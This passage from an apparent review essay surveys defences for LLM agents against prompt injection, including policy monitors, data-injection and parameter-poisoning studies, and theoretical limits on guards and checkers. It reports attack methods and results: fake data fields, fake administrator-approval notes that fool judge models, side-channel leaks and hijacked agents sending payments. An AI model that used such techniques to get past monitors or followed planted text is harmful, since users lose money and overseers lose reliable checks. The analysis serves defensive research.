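An imprecise policy is one that Sapien could have written more tightly. On Toolathlon, the policy often named the folder the agent could write to but not the exact file, so a hijacked agent could alter other files there. On AgentDojo, one policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but did not restrict the new recipient. Another misspelled a parameter's name, leaving the real parameter unrestricted. An automatic comparison with the tool's documentation would have caught this error. Writing the policies more carefully would have made almost no difference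 on AgentDojo and a modest difference on Toolathlon.

As a deliberate compromise, Sapien often lets the agent read anything if the user's request doesn't specify which sources it needs. One of AgentDojo's attacker goals is to make the agent visit a particular web address. A web request can also carry data out, as it did when EchoLeak sent data through a permitted Teams service. A list of permitted addresses would block the AgentDojo attack, but it would also stop the agent from looking up pages that nobody had anticipated.

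### False data and the right tool

An attacker can also corrupt what the agent reads, so that a correct call to a permitted tool has the wrong result. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) studies planted text that imitates data instead of giving instructions. In an email record, for example, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the message. The model reads both as one stream of text, so text in the message can mislead it about who sent the email. The agent then continues the user's task using the attacker's data.

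Choi and colleagues added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent based on GPT-5.2. They also ran 935 ordinary injections, which tell the agent to do something else. With no added defence, 49.1 per cent of the data injections succeeded, compared with 0.2 per cent of the ordinary ones. Prompt Guard 2 flagged about a third of the ordinary injections and none of the data injections.

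Some defences did better, but the only one that stopped every data injection also stopped the agent from completing most of its tasks:

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

The random labels make it harder for planted text to pass as a genuine field. They failed when the attacker added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as when it added up all the user's transactions. Progent blocked an attack only if its policy restricted the argument that the false data had changed. CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1 per cent of attacks through, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a bug that dropped the labels marking data as untrusted. Strict mode also tracks indirect influence, such as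 untrusted text that determines which step runs next.

The refund policy should withstand this type of attack. Even if the stranger's note leads the model to treat Anna's payment as coming from the thief's account, Sapien's rule uses ordinary code to look up the payment in the bank's records, and that code reads the account field separately from the note. However, Choi and colleagues did not test Sapien, and the protection covers only values that a rule compares with a reliable record. For example, if the user asks how much they spent last month, no rule on send_money will keep an invented payment out of the total.

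The attacker may not need to imitate a trusted field. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies parameter poisoning, in which outside text supplies a false value for one argument of a call that the user wants. For example, if the user asks for a calendar event at a restaurant, the agent might take the address from a misleading review. In 144 test cases based on AgentDojo, the agent executed a call containing the false value 93.06 per cent of the time with Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64 per cent with GPT-4o.

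The AuthorityFlow defence fixes which parts of the data may determine which facts before it examines a proposed call. For example, a review might be a good source for whether a restaurant is noisy but not for its address. AuthorityFlow then works out which facts each of the call's arguments depends on and finds the evidence for each fact. It accepts an argument only if the evidence supports every fact behind it and every source of that evidence is allowed to determine the fact it supports.

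With Qwen3.6-27B, AuthorityFlow reduced the attack success rate to 9.03 per cent, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 90.28 to 82.64 per cent. With CaMeL, only 0.69 per cent of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 43.75 per cent of tasks. Most of AuthorityFlow's protection came from checking sources, and without that check 62.5 per cent of attacks succeeded.

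AuthorityFlow relies on a language model for these judgments, so it doesn't offer the certainty of a fixed rule. When Wang and colleagues replaced the checking model with Llama-3.3-70B, the attack success rate rose to 24.31 per cent and task completion fell to 62.5 per cent. An attacker might also be able to fool the checking model directly. Wang and colleagues list the model's robustness as future work.

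### Payments to people the user knows

A rule can be correct about the recipient and still let the user lose money. NOMOS, for example, allowed 8 payments totalling $710 in 288 attacked runs. The planted text asked for a transaction that included the account number of someone the user had recently had pizza with. According to Yu and colleagues, the agent usually sent the money to that person instead of the attacker. An attack adapted to the defence produced 7 more payments, worth $610, in 144 runs.

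Losses were much larger with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. In 11 of 140 runs, it followed planted instructions to pay people the user had paid before, sending a total of $41,250. Of this, $40,000 went out in four $10,000 payments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

NOMOS had two rules that might have stopped these payments. One allowed payments only to people the user had named or already paid, and the companion was one of them. The other required the user to have requested the change, but it treated any payment to a known payee as requested.

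The attacker gained nothing, and the payments to the companion look like mistakes by the agent. But someone who wanted to harm the user could aim for the same result, and a dishonest former landlord might already be on the list of known payees. A better rule would tie each payment to a request for that particular payment, but Yu and colleagues have not tested one. Sapien can write rules like this when the user makes a specific request, but a request such as "handle my inbox" provides little detail for writing them.

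### Tools whose arguments hide their effect

In their tests, Tiffany and colleagues mostly avoided broad tools such as run_python, whose effects Sapien can't determine by checking their arguments. AgentDojo has no such tools. On Toolathlon, they barred every agent from the Python tool and required Sapien's policies to limit the terminal to certain commands, such as the text-search tool grep. Sapien's results therefore don't apply to a coding agent that can run any program.

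Developers can replace a broad tool with several narrow ones. For example, a tool that returns the sales total for a given month is much easier to restrict than a Python tool with access to the whole sales database. But somebody has to build and maintain each narrow tool, and the agent can't perform a calculation that nobody planned for. Barring Toolathlon's Python tool affected only a handful of tasks, though losing such a tool would be a bigger problem for an agent whose main job is programming.

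Pillar Security researcher Ariel Fogel said allow-lists had made some prompt injection attacks easier because the commands the agent needed were already approved, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command, and an allow-list removes that check for approved commands, though it gives the agent no more power than it would have with no checks at all. If an approved command can start other programs, the attacker can do a great deal without the user being asked. The objection is strongest against lists of broad commands and weaker against rules that also restrict arguments.

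### Harm without a forbidden call

One of AgentDojo's attacker goals only requires the agent to include a certain sentence in its answer. This goal accounts for 36 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against Sapien, because a final answer involves no tool call. A false answer can do damage. If the agent wrongly tells the user that Anna already has her refund, the user may never send it.

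A system can also check the final answer, and Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to detect unsafe data there. But people often ask an agent to read outside text because they want to know what the text contains, so a rule that kept all untrusted data out of the answer would block a simple summary of a web page.

A hijacked agent can also leak information through side channels, which are observable features of permitted activity, such as its timing. Suppose a policy allows ten different searches in any order, and an outsider can see their order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so the order can carry up to log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits, which is enough for a six-digit login code (about 19.9 bits). Tiffany and colleagues do not try to prevent such leaks. Requiring a fixed order would close this channel, but it would take away some of the freedom that Sapien gives the agent, and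 the agent could still leak information by varying the timing of its searches.

An attacker may also just want the agent to stop working. Tiffany and colleagues describe Sapien as providing safety, which means that certain bad things never happen, but not liveness, which means that something good eventually happens.

AuthorityFlow blocked most of the poisoned calls, but this often left the user's task unfinished. With AuthorityFlow, Qwen3.6-27B completed 82.64 per cent of tasks when there was no attack but only 27.08 per cent under attack. Wang and colleagues then added a component that proposed a corrected value, which had to pass the same checks. This raised task completion under attack to 58.33 per cent without changing the attack success rate.

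### Mimicry and non-control-data attacks

Attacks that stay within permitted behavior long predate LLM agents. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied detectors that learned which system calls a program normally made. A typical detector stored every sequence of six consecutive calls seen in normal use, then looked for sequences it had not recorded. An attacker who controlled the program could try to do harm using only recorded sequences, which Wagner and Soto called a mimicry attack. They modified an existing exploit so that it evaded pH, a real detector.

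Most of these detectors ignored a call's arguments, so opening a shared library to read it looked the same as opening the password file to change it. An allow-list of tool names has the same weakness, since it can't distinguish Anna's refund from a payment to the thief.

*Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2005) describes another way to stay within permitted behavior. Many attacks corrupt the data that determines which instruction runs next, and defenders had developed protections against this. A non-control-data attack leaves the program's intended path alone and changes other data the program relies on, such as a record of whether a user has logged in. Chen and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on several kinds of server, including web and file-transfer servers, and predicted that attackers would turn to them once defenders had blocked the more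 familiar methods.

Data injection resembles this closely, because the agent follows the user's task but uses false data. The results for GPT-5.2 also fit the prediction, since training had reduced the success rate of ordinary injections to 0.2 per cent, while about half of the data injections worked. But Choi and colleagues wrote the data injections for their study and took the ordinary ones from an existing benchmark, so newly written ordinary injections might have succeeded more often.

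The older problems have persisted. Twenty years after Chen and colleagues' paper, *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) judged that defenders had still not dealt with the threat adequately. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports that mimicry attacks work well against several detectors that analyze records of system activity. ProvAgent itself, which learns the normal behavior of each identity on a system, held up when its developers tested it on one dataset with an existing attack program, but that test does not show how it would cope with an attacker who had studied it.

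*Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* argues that almost all attacks on unsafe programs disrupt the intended flow of data, whether or not they change which instructions run. CaMeL and FORGE use labels to apply much the same idea to agents.

The comparison is less useful for repairs. A non-control-data attack needs a flaw, such as a memory error, that developers can patch. An agent misled by a false review may have no equivalent bug, because its job includes reading and using reviews.

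Mimicry attackers also had more control, because they could run their own code inside the program and plan each system call in advance. An attacker who plants text in an email relies on the model to carry out the plan, and the model may get it wrong, as it did with the pizza companion. Sapien's tests assume that the attacker has full control, so they are closer to mimicry than most real prompt injections are.

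Defenders of agents can tailor a policy to a single task, whereas a detector like pH had to accept everything a program did in normal use. A policy for one refund can permit just two calls, which leaves an attacker much less normal behavior to imitate.

An attacker can do harm by changing only the text a program produces. Wagner and Soto gave the example of a compromised mail program that could change "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a chief executive. A detector that looked only at system calls could do little about this. They thought an attacker could do only limited harm to the rest of the system without system calls. But altered text is a bigger problem with agents, because people often use them to produce reports, messages and code, which other people or programs then act on.

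### Asking a model or a person to judge

Sapien's semantic predicates use a language model to check a single value, for example whether a draft email matches the notes it summarises. On AgentDojo, these checks added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per task. They also made mistakes, such as blocking an update to a rent payment because the user had called it a standing order and the bank had stored it as a single payment.

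The security tests by Tiffany and colleagues don't show how much these checks help. A narrow question should be harder to manipulate than a general one about whether the agent is behaving properly. AlignmentCheck, a judge that reads the agent's whole context and checks whether its actions match the user's request, allowed 94 of Choi and colleagues' 108 data injections. The agent was doing what the user had asked, so there was little for the judge to flag. A judge given a narrow question can also fail if the attacker has corrupted the text it compares against.

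Human confirmation has the same weakness if the person sees only the agent's account of events. In one demonstration, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mistook an outsider's comment for one from a project's maintainer. In another, planted text led them to treat some code as if they had already reviewed it. All three agents asked the user to approve the next command, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the false information. Choi and colleagues conclude that users would probably approve, but they did not report how often users actually do.

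AlignmentCheck's warnings would not have helped much either. It referred the other 14 data injections to a person, but only one warning correctly identified the planted data as the cause, and the other 13 gave unrelated reasons.

A confirmation request would be more useful if its details came from a reliable source. For a refund, the monitor could show the user the account number from the proposed call beside the one in the bank's record. A developer could likewise open the code outside the agent before approving it, but Choi and colleagues note that this defeats the purpose of an automated review. Frequent requests tire people, so confirmation works best for rare and irreversible actions. Tiffany and colleagues would add confirmation as a separate step after Sapien's check, because one can't tell from a user's request how much risk they are willing to take.

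### Removing a capability

Another approach is to give the agent fewer capabilities. Rittenhouse and Johnson warned against combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Meta's "Rule of Two" limits an agent to two of these three properties in any session that doesn't require human approval.

This approach doesn't require anyone to predict the attack. An agent that never reads outside text can't receive a planted instruction from it, and an agent with no way to send data out can't leak that data directly. But the refund agent reads private bank records, sees notes written by strangers and sends money to other people's accounts. Under the Rule of Two, it would have to ask for approval, which brings back the problems of human confirmation. Hiding the payment notes from the agent might do no harm for a simple refund, but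 it would not work if Anna had written her new account number in her note.

Fogel called both ideas helpful ways to limit damage but not complete defences, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He said researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the three properties. The false campus route is a plausible example, because the agent needs untrusted data and permission to write a file, but no secrets or way to send them out. The trifecta is mainly a guide to preventing data theft, so it offers less protection against sabotage.

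### Adding a rule afterwards

Once an attack is known, defenders can write a rule against it. Wagner and Soto doubted this would help signature-based detectors much, since attackers could produce many variants of an attack with the same effect. A rule that restricts an agent's actions, such as making a payment, can stay effective longer, because rewording the text an attacker planted doesn't change the payment it triggers.

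In Yu and colleagues' model, P is the set of properties that the monitor can test, such as whether the user has paid the recipient before. For an attack x, π(x) is the set of properties in P that the harmful call must have. Two attacks with the same π(x) need only one rule, however different their wording. NOMOS needed only three rules for AgentDojo's banking suite because the attacker goals in that suite have three distinct sets of properties.

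Under this model, a new rule won't help if a harmful call and a legitimate one have exactly the same properties in P, because any rule based on P must allow both or block both. To stop the payments to the pizza companion without blocking other payments to known people, NOMOS would need a new property, such as whether the user had asked for that specific payment. For the campus route, the new property would be whether the path is safe, and checking it would require accurate information about the construction zones.

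Even a good new rule arrives only after someone has discovered the attack, possibly by losing money to it. The rule can also block legitimate work that resembles the attack. A company could replay past tasks against the rule before switching it on, as Yu and colleagues do with NOMOS, but if an attack looks like normal work, the company will still have to choose between letting the attack through and blocking legitimate work.

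## Could a complete set of rules exist in principle?

A complete set of rules would block everything harmful and allow everything legitimate. Whether one can exist depends mostly on what is being checked. A monitor that checks each action before it happens can enforce many policies perfectly. But if a checker has to approve arbitrary programs before they run, no set of rules can be complete, even if a company adds a new rule after every attack.

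The 2026 papers discussed below are all preprints that have not been peer reviewed. Their proofs mostly adapt theorems established decades ago, so the main uncertainty is how well their assumptions fit real agents.

### What a monitor can learn from one run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. The monitor knows only what has happened so far in the current run and can only stop the program, so it can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some finite point, after which nothing the program does can make the run compliant again.

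"Never send money to a stranger" is a safety property because a run breaks it at the moment of payment, and the monitor can stop the program just before. Rules that depend on earlier actions can also be safety properties, as Basin and colleagues (2012) point out for history-based access controls. The refund policy's limit of one payment per request is one such rule.

"Anna eventually gets her refund" is not a safety property. If the agent hasn't paid her yet, it still might, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

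A monitor cannot tell from a single run whether an agent obeys the rule "the output does not depend on the secret". Suppose a stranger asks when the user is free, and the agent replies "Tuesday". If it would have said so whatever the user's bank balance, the reply reveals nothing about the balance. If it would have said "Wednesday" for a lower balance, the reply leaks information. The run looks the same in both cases, so the monitor would have to know what the agent would have done with a different secret. Systems that label data, such as CaMeL and FORGE, can instead enforce a stricter rule that nothing the secret may have influenced can leave. A monitor can check this rule in a single run, but it will also block some replies that would have been the same whatever the secret was.

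*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress actions and insert new ones as well as stop the program. An edit automaton can therefore hold an action back and release it later, which lets it enforce some policies that are not safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton enforces this policy by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives and then releasing both, so a payment that is never confirmed is never sent.

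A monitor that has to decide immediately can't do this. If it allows the payment, it can't take the money back when no confirmation follows, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have complied. Some agent systems can delay certain effects. Tether, for example, can delay file changes but not network requests.

### How agents complicate the theory

Ray identifies four ways in which agents depart from this classical picture:

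- The monitor may rely on a fallible judge, such as a language model that decides whether an email contains personal data.
- Many actions are irreversible.
- Actions carry unlimited data, such as any account number or message, so there are infinitely many possible actions.
- Untrusted content can steer what the agent proposes.

No single theorem in the paper covers all four, and each has its own assumptions. The simplest case assumes that every test in the policy gives the right answer and ignores how blocking affects the agent's later behavior. For irreversible actions, Ray proves that a monitor can stop every violation without ever interfering with a compliant run if and only if the policy is a safety property and the monitor can recognise which sequences of actions are still acceptable.

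The policy must be a safety property because otherwise some run would break it even though, after each action, the run could still have turned out to be compliant. The monitor would have to allow each of those actions, and so would allow the whole forbidden run. The refund policy meets both conditions because it only compares account numbers, amounts and earlier payments.

With a fallible judge, some errors are unavoidable. For any given rate of missed violations, the information available to the judge sets a minimum rate of false blocks, and no combination of judges can go below it with the same information. This theorem assumes that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent proposes next.

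If blocking does change the agent's behavior, calculating the best trade-off requires a model of how the agent reacts. Ray describes two systems that behave identically when nothing is blocked. After a block, one ends safely and the other may propose a new violation. No one can tell them apart from recordings of unblocked runs, which fundamentally limits replay tests like Tether's.

Ray also tested live agents on AgentDojo. A small language model acting as the judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. But it blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the judge and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes those 5 as evidence that blocking changed what the agent did next.

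A developer can also use known violations to set the judge's threshold, so that the expected chance of a harmful run stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds only if future violations are statistically similar to the known ones, which is a poor assumption for zero-day attacks. The method may also meet the limit by blocking everything, as it did with all 23 judges when Ray set the limit at 5 per cent in a test on short instructions.

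The guarantee weakens further if an attacker can change the text the judge reads. Ray's upper bound on the chance of a harmful run is then δ + Hη, where δ is the developer's limit, H is the number of steps, and η is the most the attacker can raise the chance of a miss at any one step. In a test of 11 judges, adding a 16-token note that claimed an administrator's approval raised the miss rate of 8 of them by 20 to 60 percentage points. If δ is 5 per cent and η is 20 percentage points, the bound exceeds 100 per cent at five steps, so it no longer guarantees anything.

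Ray's last two theorems are about checking the rules themselves, for example to find out whether a policy could ever block anything. If the policy language has two counters that can go up or down and that rules can test for zero, no algorithm can answer this question for every policy. An algorithm exists for a more limited language in which counters only go up, rules compare each counter with a fixed number, and each recipient has separate counters. This language can still express spending caps, a requirement to log in first, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

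### A program that nobody can certify

All these results concern actions that the monitor checks one at a time. A checker has a harder job if the agent submits a whole program, as it does with run_python, and the checker must decide from the code whether the program is safe to run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that we can adapt to payments:

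```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes
        send $1,000 to the thief
```

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. There are no counterexamples below 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved the conjecture. This program is safe if the conjecture is true and unsafe if it is false. Pérez-Acle ran a version for a million steps and it did nothing forbidden, but that doesn't show what it would do later. A checker would need a proof of the conjecture to certify the program as safe.

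Somebody may find a proof one day, so this example alone doesn't make a complete rulebook impossible. Pérez-Acle's theorem covers every rulebook that is checkable, meaning that each program it certifies comes with finite evidence that a computer can verify. The theorem states that no such rulebook can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. The proof assumes a general programming language with no limit on time or memory:

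1. Take any program M, and write a second program that runs M internally and pays the thief only if M finishes.
2. The second program is safe exactly when M runs forever.
3. If a complete rulebook existed, it would contain evidence that the second program is safe whenever M runs forever.
4. We could then run M and search for that evidence at the same time. Either M would finish or the evidence would turn up, so we would always find out whether M finishes.
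5. This would solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

Violations are easier to establish. If a program pays the thief at step 5,000, that number is the evidence, and anyone can check it by running the program for 5,000 steps. A rulebook can therefore cover every unsafe program, even though it can't cover every safe one. For some other rules, finite evidence is not enough on either side:

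| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

For example, a program may publish "0" when run with one secret and nothing so far when run with another. The program may be leaking the secret, or the second run may just be slower.

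Adding rules doesn't solve the problem. Given any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, we can write a program that searches the rulebook for evidence that the program itself is safe, and pays the thief if it finds any. The rulebook can't certify this program, because the program would then find the evidence and pay the thief. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe but uncertified. If someone adds a rule to certify it, we can write another such program for the larger rulebook. Pérez-Acle shows that the uncertified program need only be slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

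A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because the checker can run the program until the limit. But if the checker finishes well before the limit, a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the result. A checker that is right about every program therefore needs roughly as much time as the limit allows. In the worst case, checking the code in advance is not much faster than running the program in a sandbox.

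### Blacklists, allow-lists and exact guards

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no finite blacklist of individual programs can block every version of a dangerous program. There are infinitely many ways to rewrite a program without changing what it computes, for example by adding code that never runs, so a finite list must leave some out. This doesn't rule out general rules, since a single rule such as "no payments to strangers" covers infinitely many payments. Franco and Gershenson also prove a stronger result, that no algorithm can block all the programs equivalent to a dangerous one and nothing else.

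An allow-list of tools doesn't avoid the problem if it includes an interpreter, which runs any program it receives as data. The agent can then run a dangerous program by calling only approved tools. This result doesn't apply to an allow-list without such a tool.

Real agents have limited time and memory. Franco and Gershenson show that the safety of such agents is decidable if an algorithm can recognise the dangerous programs, but checking it can still take too long. If an agent's context holds L entries, each with B + 1 possible values, a checker that can only test the agent's responses may need (B + 1)^L + L − 1 tests to be certain. For ten entries with ten possible values each, that is about 10 billion tests. A checker that can read the agent's code may do better, but no known method is fast in every case.

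In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give an exact condition for when a perfect guard on a model's output can exist. They assume that the model could produce any finite string. A perfect guard, which never lets a forbidden output through and never stops a permitted one, is possible exactly when an algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm can serve as the guard, and a perfect guard would provide such an algorithm.

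A policy against a list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a policy against programs that would perform a harmful action does not. Neither does a policy that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic. When a policy fails the condition, every guard gets infinitely many outputs wrong. A guard could still block everything forbidden, but it would also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

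### Checking an action instead of a program

Amer and colleagues reach a more encouraging result for monitors that check a program as it runs. If the policy specifies which actions are harmful, and the monitor can observe and stop every action, it can enforce the policy perfectly by stopping the program just before the first harmful one. The monitor could let the Goldbach program run for years and stop it only if it was about to pay the thief, without anyone needing to know whether the conjecture is true.

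*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) makes a similar distinction using Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting problem. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. But a call to send_money contains only a recipient and an amount, so the monitor can check it without analysing the program or model that proposed it. McCann, who works for the company Mashin, recommends routing all of an agent's effects through declared actions like this one. He acknowledges that a system built this way will enforce a bad policy just as reliably as a good one.

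The distinction is less helpful for run_python because its argument is a program. So a monitor would have to check the program's actions while it runs, as Tether does.

It is also less helpful when the harm is in the content of a message or file. Amer and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, no monitor that must judge a text before delivery can be perfect. Many semantic attacks don't involve this obstacle. The false campus route, for example, got through because the monitor had no map of the construction zones, and computability theory doesn't rule out giving it one.

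### How often the worst cases occur

These theorems show that errors must exist, but they give no failure rate. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for only 8 steps missed up to 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Agents don't write random programs, so these figures don't predict how a checker would perform in practice, but they suggest that hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them.

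Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one. It could allow only a long enough finite list of common, harmless outputs. But building that list requires knowing which outputs are harmless, and no single algorithm can work that out for every policy.

An attacker can seek out rare cases, so the worst case matters more for security than for ordinary reliability. Still, the attacks described so far exploited broad rules, false data and unchecked routes, and none relied on an undecidable problem. Such weaknesses are usually easier to find than a program that defeats every possible checker.

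### The guarantee that remains

A checker doesn't have to certify every safe program to be useful. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs that it must allow from those that it may allow. Let O be the programs that it is obliged to admit, A those that it does admit, and S all the safe ones. The checker does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ S.

A complete set of rules must admit every program in O, the set of programs it is required to allow, and no program outside S, the set of safe programs. A checker that always gives an answer can do this if and only if an algorithm can decide membership in some set A that contains O and lies within S. If the checker may never answer for some programs, the algorithm only needs to confirm each member of A in finite time. The impossibility theorem applies when O includes every safe program, because A must then equal S.

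Some systems already work this way. Some operating systems let users add small programs to the kernel through a mechanism called eBPF. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. With proof-carrying code, the supplier has to attach a proof of safety that the recipient's computer can check.

However, the checker also refuses some legitimate programs, and a crude rule may refuse many. Pérez-Acle measured this on very small model programs, using a rule that rejected any program containing the forbidden instruction, even if the program would never run it. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe programs with three internal states and 47.3 per cent of those with five.

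The same reasoning applies to tool calls. It fits the four-premise argument for policy checks, which requires a policy to allow at least one way to complete the user's task, but not every way. For Anna's refund, O could contain only the $40 payment to her account, while A could contain every payment the refund policy allows, including one cent to the stranger. The policy meets the condition as long as the user considers all of these payments harmless.

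But all these theorems assume that somebody has already defined S by fixing the line between permitted and forbidden. In Pérez-Acle's model, the forbidden action is a specified event, which may not include every harm the user cares about. If nobody has considered the danger of refunding a year's payments, a policy that allows those refunds will seem to satisfy A ⊆ S. A narrower A makes such mistakes less likely because it allows fewer potentially harmful actions, but it also blocks more legitimate requests.
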